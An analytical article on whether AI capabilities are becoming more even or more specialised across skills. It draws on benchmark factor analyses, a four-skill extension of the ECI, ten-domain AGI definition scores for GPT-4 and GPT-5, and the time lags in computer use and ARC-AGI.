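Scores on different benchmarks remain correlated even after accounting for improvement over time. When Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the date trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the average correlation was still 0.71, and the share of variation explained by a single general factor fell from 90% to 77%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar share, 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch's study of "Claudiness"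 found only about half, so the share depends heavily on which benchmarks researchers include.

Krakauer argues that models have become more specialised. On four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. This decline is poor evidence that profiles became less even, because the groups contain only eight, seven and four models. Leading models were also close to the ceiling on tests such as GSM8K and HumanEval by late 2024, and small differences near a ceiling are mostly noise, which weakens correlations.

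Specialisation by company seems to account for a smaller part of the unevenness. When Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on 18 cognitive capabilities, performance varied more across capabilities than across model families.

### Four skills instead of one

A single index can't represent both people and models well. Most people do very well on simple visual physics and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. In September 2026, researchers published an extension of the ECI that gives every test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty b, a guessing rate g and a weight for each skill:

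expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b).

The fit includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. The researchers named each skill after looking at the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best models in September 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, VPCT | Near skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
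| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro | Near skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people | None |

The last row provides little information about current models, because nobody had run the benchmarks that define this skill on any model released after mid-2024. In science, domain experts scored 43% on one set of chemistry questions and the best model scored 81%, but these questions, like GPQA, mainly test breadth of knowledge.

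If the forecasts are right, models will have passed most of the human groups on three of the four skills by mid-2028. Their capabilities would then be more even in the limited sense that fewer skills would be below the human level. The skills could still be improving at different speeds, and the models' lead over people could still be larger on some skills than on others.

The forecasts rest on sparse data, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of skills. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, with similar rules for other groups. They also built in an expectation that each new release in a model family would improve on the one before. This second assumption matters for convergence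 because, where a recent model has few scores on a skill, its estimated improvement on that skill comes partly from the assumption.

Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs converged on a second solution, which fits the scores equally well but places the human groups differently. In that solution, the best models were still below average adults in fluid intelligence and close to passing every human group in agentic work, so which skill is behind depends on the solution.

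GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, beat the median successful player on most levels of ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter. This is indirect evidence for the solution that puts models above average adults. But ARC Prize did not select its testers for experience or ability at puzzles, so the result can't test the forecast for domain experts. ARC-AGI-3 is also not one of the benchmarks that mainly define the skill. Two that are, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, have little room left to show further progress, because models were already scoring about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and 90% on VPCT by February 2026.

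### The ten-domain profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a well-educated adult on ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100 means human level on all ten. The comparison excludes physical skills.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
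| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The standard deviation of scores across the ten abilities rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, so the profile became slightly less even by this measure, whereas Gemini's became more even on the jaggedness index. The spread grew because mathematics and reasoning improved a lot while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve at all. However, GPT-5 scored zero on only one ability, compared with four for GPT-4, which suggests a more even profile.

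The total does not show this disagreement because strengths can offset weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions the use of a plain average for that reason. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would be zero for both models.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that GPT-5.4 in an agent harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach the human level on all ten abilities. Two assessors could also give the same model different total scores, because the framework describes tasks but lets assessors choose how to test them.

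Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 44% and GPT-5 scored 71%, while people averaged 89%. They consider storing new memories the hardest problem, because a model's parameters do not change after training. They think solving it will take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that a public model will score above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030.

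That is in effect a forecast of convergence, since the total can exceed 95 only if every ability scores more than 5. But part of the convergence would come from the scoring, which caps each ability at 10. GPT-5 had already reached that maximum in mathematics in 2025, so a model that proves famous conjectures would score no higher.

### Closing gaps and new ones

Computer use is one of the better examples of a domain catching up with software. Claude Opus 5's results on OSWorld 2.0 suggest a computer-use time horizon of nearly 1.6 hours in July 2026. METR's software horizon was around that length in spring 2025, so computer use lagged by roughly 15 months, down from about two years in METR's 2025 comparison. This estimate is rough, and the lag is longer if the lower of Opus 5's two leaderboard entries is the right one.

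Models passed the average person more quickly on later versions of ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzle benchmarks. This took about five years on the first version, from 2019 to the end of 2024, and 11 months on the second. It took about six months on the third, if scores on the public and unpublished games of ARC-AGI-3 are comparable. All three versions use coloured grids, however, so developers may have become better at that kind of task in particular.

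New tests keep exposing weaknesses, but their designers choose tasks that current models fail, so low initial scores don't show that capability profiles are becoming less even. How long each weakness lasts is more informative, although faster progress in general would shorten that time too.

The strongest evidence for divergence comes from mathematics, where AI's lead over people has become too large for the usual scales to measure. No one had proved the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so the human mean and standard deviation on that task are both zero, and the z-score in the jaggedness index is undefined. Setting it to the limit of +3 would give the proof the same score as a very good exam result. An index built this way can show weak skills catching up but misses any growth in AI's lead where scores are already at the limit.

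Some abilities have hardly any recent scores. In METR's 2025 figures, Tesla's driving system was diverging from software by all three definitions, and household robotics may be diverging too. Leaving such domains out of a profile makes capabilities look more even than they are.
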